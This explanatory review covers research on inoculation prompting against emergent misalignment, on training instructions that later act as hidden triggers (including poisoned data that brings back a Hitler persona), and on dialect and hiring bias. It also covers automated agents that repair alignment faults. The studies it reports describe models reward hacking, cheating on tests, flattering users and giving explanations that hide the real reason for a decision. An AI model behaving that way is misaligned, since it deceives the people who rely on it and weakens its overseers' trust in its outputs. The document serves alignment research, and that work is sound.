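Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then repeated the training with an instruction added to every example, and tested the model without the instruction. If the instruction had been to speak Spanish, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. If it had been to use capitals, the model answered in Spanish but hardly ever capitalised.

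They think the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. For a choice between two responses, the push that training gives to the demonstrated one is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model would speak Spanish 2% of the time, the push is 0.98. If the instruction raises that to 90%, the push is only 0.10, so the model has less reason to change its general behaviour. In support of this, instructions that described the behaviour worked, while similar ones that didn't mention it failed.

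Tan and colleagues used the same method against emergent misalignment. They added one sentence describing the assistant as malicious to three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and answers that expressed odd tastes in art and music. Models trained on each dataset still learned its narrow behaviour but showed much less misalignment on ordinary questions.

Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model could also learn something useful from flawed examples. They trained a small open model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that all cheated on a visible test. With two of their four inoculation instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, perhaps because it still learned from the cheating programs how to follow requests and write valid code. The method also reduced flattery in a maths task, toxicity in replies to online posts, and reliance on a misleading clue in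 restaurant reviews. The restaurant review evaluation reversed the clue, a situation absent from the training data.

A developer can choose an instruction by checking how strongly it produces the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. Telling the model to "behave" as if a user's solution was correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond" that way. A developer must also know what the bad behaviour is. Early experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

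The strongest practical evidence comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning in production environments. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using the technique when training its Claude models.

The UK AI Security Institute followed up this work outside Anthropic's systems in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). A commenter on Golechha and colleagues' post pointed out that an instruction to cheat had produced the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. Most rates were low and the margins of error wide, so this is weak evidence against the method.

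### When the instruction becomes a trigger

Inoculation gives a model another way to tell contexts apart. The model can fit every training example by misbehaving only when it sees the added instruction. Tan and colleagues found that they could bring the behaviour back fairly easily with other instructions. Wichers and colleagues found that two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave on request after inoculation.

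Dubiński and colleagues looked for less obvious triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the sentence about a malicious assistant, then asked their usual questions under various system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. Some prompts that only asked for truthfulness or frankness produced misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

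In another test, the training data combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all to questions in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in that format. Adding an inoculation instruction during training largely suppressed this in nine of ten runs. But when the researchers repeated the instruction after training, those nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Instructions with a similar or even opposite meaning also brought the persona back in some of them. A different inoculation instruction did better, as only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

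The researchers also returned to the dataset in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching. Betley's team had found no broad misalignment in models trained on it. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 again did well on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. The original finding was right about the questions Betley's team asked, but it didn't cover prompts like those in the training data.

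### Why inoculation worked better at Anthropic

These tests trained models to copy fixed answers, mostly ones the models hadn't written. In reinforcement learning, a model instead learns from its own attempts (on-policy training). Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for them.

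Training on a model's own wrong answers, rather than another model's, reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. When the researchers repeated the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of questions after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Harmless instructions with similar wording no longer caused any misalignment.

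Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers, the training instruction produced misalignment in 18.4% of its own answers. The rate dropped to 3.1% when the training data included the other model's reasoning. It was 6.3% when the researchers generated answers with reasoning but removed the reasoning before training, so training on the reasoning itself probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

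The reasoning may help because it supplies an innocent motive, such as the user wanting a wrong answer as part of a game. Tan and colleagues also cite research in which explanatory notes in a model's early training data improved its later behaviour, and a case study in which removing an explanation led to more reward hacking. Judging by their descriptions, the trivia experiment is a stricter test than either, because it checked the models under four kinds of prompt, including one that repeated the training instruction. But its reasoning explained why a bad answer was acceptable, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining the reasons for good conduct would carry over equally well to unfamiliar situations.

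Dubiński and colleagues suggest another reason for Anthropic's better result. Cheating on a programming test is less closely associated with malice than planting security flaws or imitating Hitler, so the instruction may have a weaker association to counteract. Anthropic also measured its 75% to 90% reduction without the training instruction in the prompt. When MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a version of the method in which they rewrote old attempts and trained the model to copy them, misalignment persisted, especially when the model worked as an agent.

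None of these tests combined inoculation, reinforcement learning and a search for triggers, so Anthropic's method may leave little conditional misalignment, or it may leave some that ordinary tests don't detect.

### Predicting which prompts will bring it back

A developer can't try every prompt, so it would help to predict which ones are risky. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared two ways to do this. One measures how close a prompt is in meaning to the training instruction. The other uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network after it reads a prompt and before it starts to answer.

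For each prompt t, they calculated

average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

where h(q, t) is the hidden state after the prompt and a question, μ is the average hidden state over the inoculated training examples, and cos is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A high score means that the prompt puts the model in a state like the one it was in during training.

Researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of bad advice about subjects such as medicine, finance and security. After inoculation, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt, but 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. Across the prompts they tried, the rate of misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the hidden-state score and 0.67 with similarity of meaning. For the larger model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. The difference was greater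 when the inoculated habit was writing in capitals, where similarity of meaning had no predictive value.

This could explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger, since it may put the model in much the same state. But the evidence is a correlation in two related models, and nobody altered the hidden states to see whether the behaviour changed. A developer also can't calculate the score without access to the model's internals and knowing which examples were bad. The score would therefore help a developer who used inoculation deliberately more than one who overlooked a few poisoned recipes.

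Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies are worth using. They often eliminate misalignment on ordinary questions, and they usually make it rarer even when a prompt contains a trigger. The Hitler persona is an exception because the training instruction produced it more reliably than the original format had. For a chatbot that mostly gets ordinary questions, confining the behaviour prevents a lot of harm. But a developer who sees a clean test result may wrongly assume the behaviour has gone.

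### Prejudice that a dialect brings out

Researchers had found a similar pattern in racial bias before anyone described emergent misalignment. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English (*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, 2024). They measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer when the prompt didn't mention race, and they also asked the models about African Americans directly.

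To see what training with human feedback had changed, the study compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. The adjectives that the models associated with African Americans improved from an average of −0.2 to 1.0 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for writers of African American English did not change significantly (−1.1 to −1.0). Across the 12 models in the study, larger models showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice about dialect.

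The prejudice also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

Dialect is a proxy feature here because it carries information about race. Hofmann and colleagues think that developers filter out open racism and train models to avoid it because people recognise it, while prejudice about dialect goes unnoticed. Reward models may share this prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which they were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often preferred standard English. Training on more scores from such a model would reinforce the prejudice. But comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 can't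 prove that feedback caused the gap, because successive models can differ in other ways.

Newer models show the same prejudice. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each written in four varieties of English. They measured how strongly the models associated the speaker with words that matter to a landlord, neighbour or flatmate. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. The models favoured Nigerian Standard English over standard American English for tenants but not for flatmates, so the prejudice doesn't apply uniformly to unfamiliar English. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them.

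Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the test format also affects how much bias a model shows. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The ratings showed more dialect bias when a model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it saw one at a time. Most tests present one text at a time, but an employer who uses a model to rank applicants has it compare them side by side.

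The researchers then tried to repair the models with more data, training them to give both versions of a tweet the score that the standard English version had received. This reduced the average bias, at least for some traits, when the models rated tweets one at a time, as they had in the repair training. The improvement didn't hold consistently when they compared tweets side by side.

Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, so some models still show open prejudice too. Neither 2026 paper tested that year's leading commercial models.

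### Hiring with realistic details

Instructions that a developer adds at the time of use can fail in the same way. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide whom to interview. The résumés were identical except for names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and the models also received one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four of the open models tested.

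The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. The gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps reached about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 for some combinations of model, details and instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

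It was hard to predict which details would matter. Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting phrases about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

The models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Changing the applicant's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. They gave only ordinary reasons for hiring or rejecting a person.

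Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internals instead of their instructions. They compared a network's average internal state for prompts about Black and white people, which gave them a direction, u, in which the two differ. They then edited every internal state v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far the state lies in that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average is 4 for white applicants and 2 for Black ones, b is 3, and the edit sets this measure to 3 for everybody. They did the same for sex.

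This edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. The researchers had found the directions with short, artificial prompts that identified people by name, but the edit also worked on real résumés with realistic details. It worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. These results are better evidence than the instructions gave of a repair that carries over to unfamiliar contexts.

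The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two models but by 3.7 points for another. It requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested only two racial groups and two sexes. It also resembles deleting a column for race from a dataset. That is right for the paired résumés, which were otherwise identical and deserved the same decision, but it would be wrong for a cancer model that has to account for a real difference in risk.

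### Automated searches for a repair

Developers can also let AI systems search for better training methods. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an automated agent reduced flattery, political bias and one way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger experiment that covered ten faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and social bias.

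For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model and tried them out for up to 48 hours. They could build new training data but couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use any of the test questions. Three to five published tests supplied the score. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

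The overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that achieves 90%, 90% and 0% of the possible improvement on three tests has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing a fault on one test and ignoring the others.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. For every fault, they also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. They usually helped in simulated conversations of up to five turns in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over, which suggests that the variety of tests was important.

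The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the researchers 20%. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could try about 150 methods, while each researcher submitted an idea without seeing any results.

Larger training sets did not raise scores, so more data does not explain this success. When the researchers restricted either the training objective or the data, the objective mattered more. About three-quarters of the methods used the model's own answers, which may also help, given what Dubiński and colleagues found about on-policy training.

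In another test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on simulated conversations, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen material, because the agents had been trying to improve performance on the same kind of conversation.

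The reported checks cover unfamiliar questions, conversations and models, but not prompts designed to resemble the new training data or the data that caused a fault. Prompts of that kind exposed conditional misalignment. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring back old faults or encourage new ones such as reward-seeking.

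The method also requires a test for the fault, and some faults have no known test. Anthropic admits in its assessment of a group of cybersecurity incidents that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.
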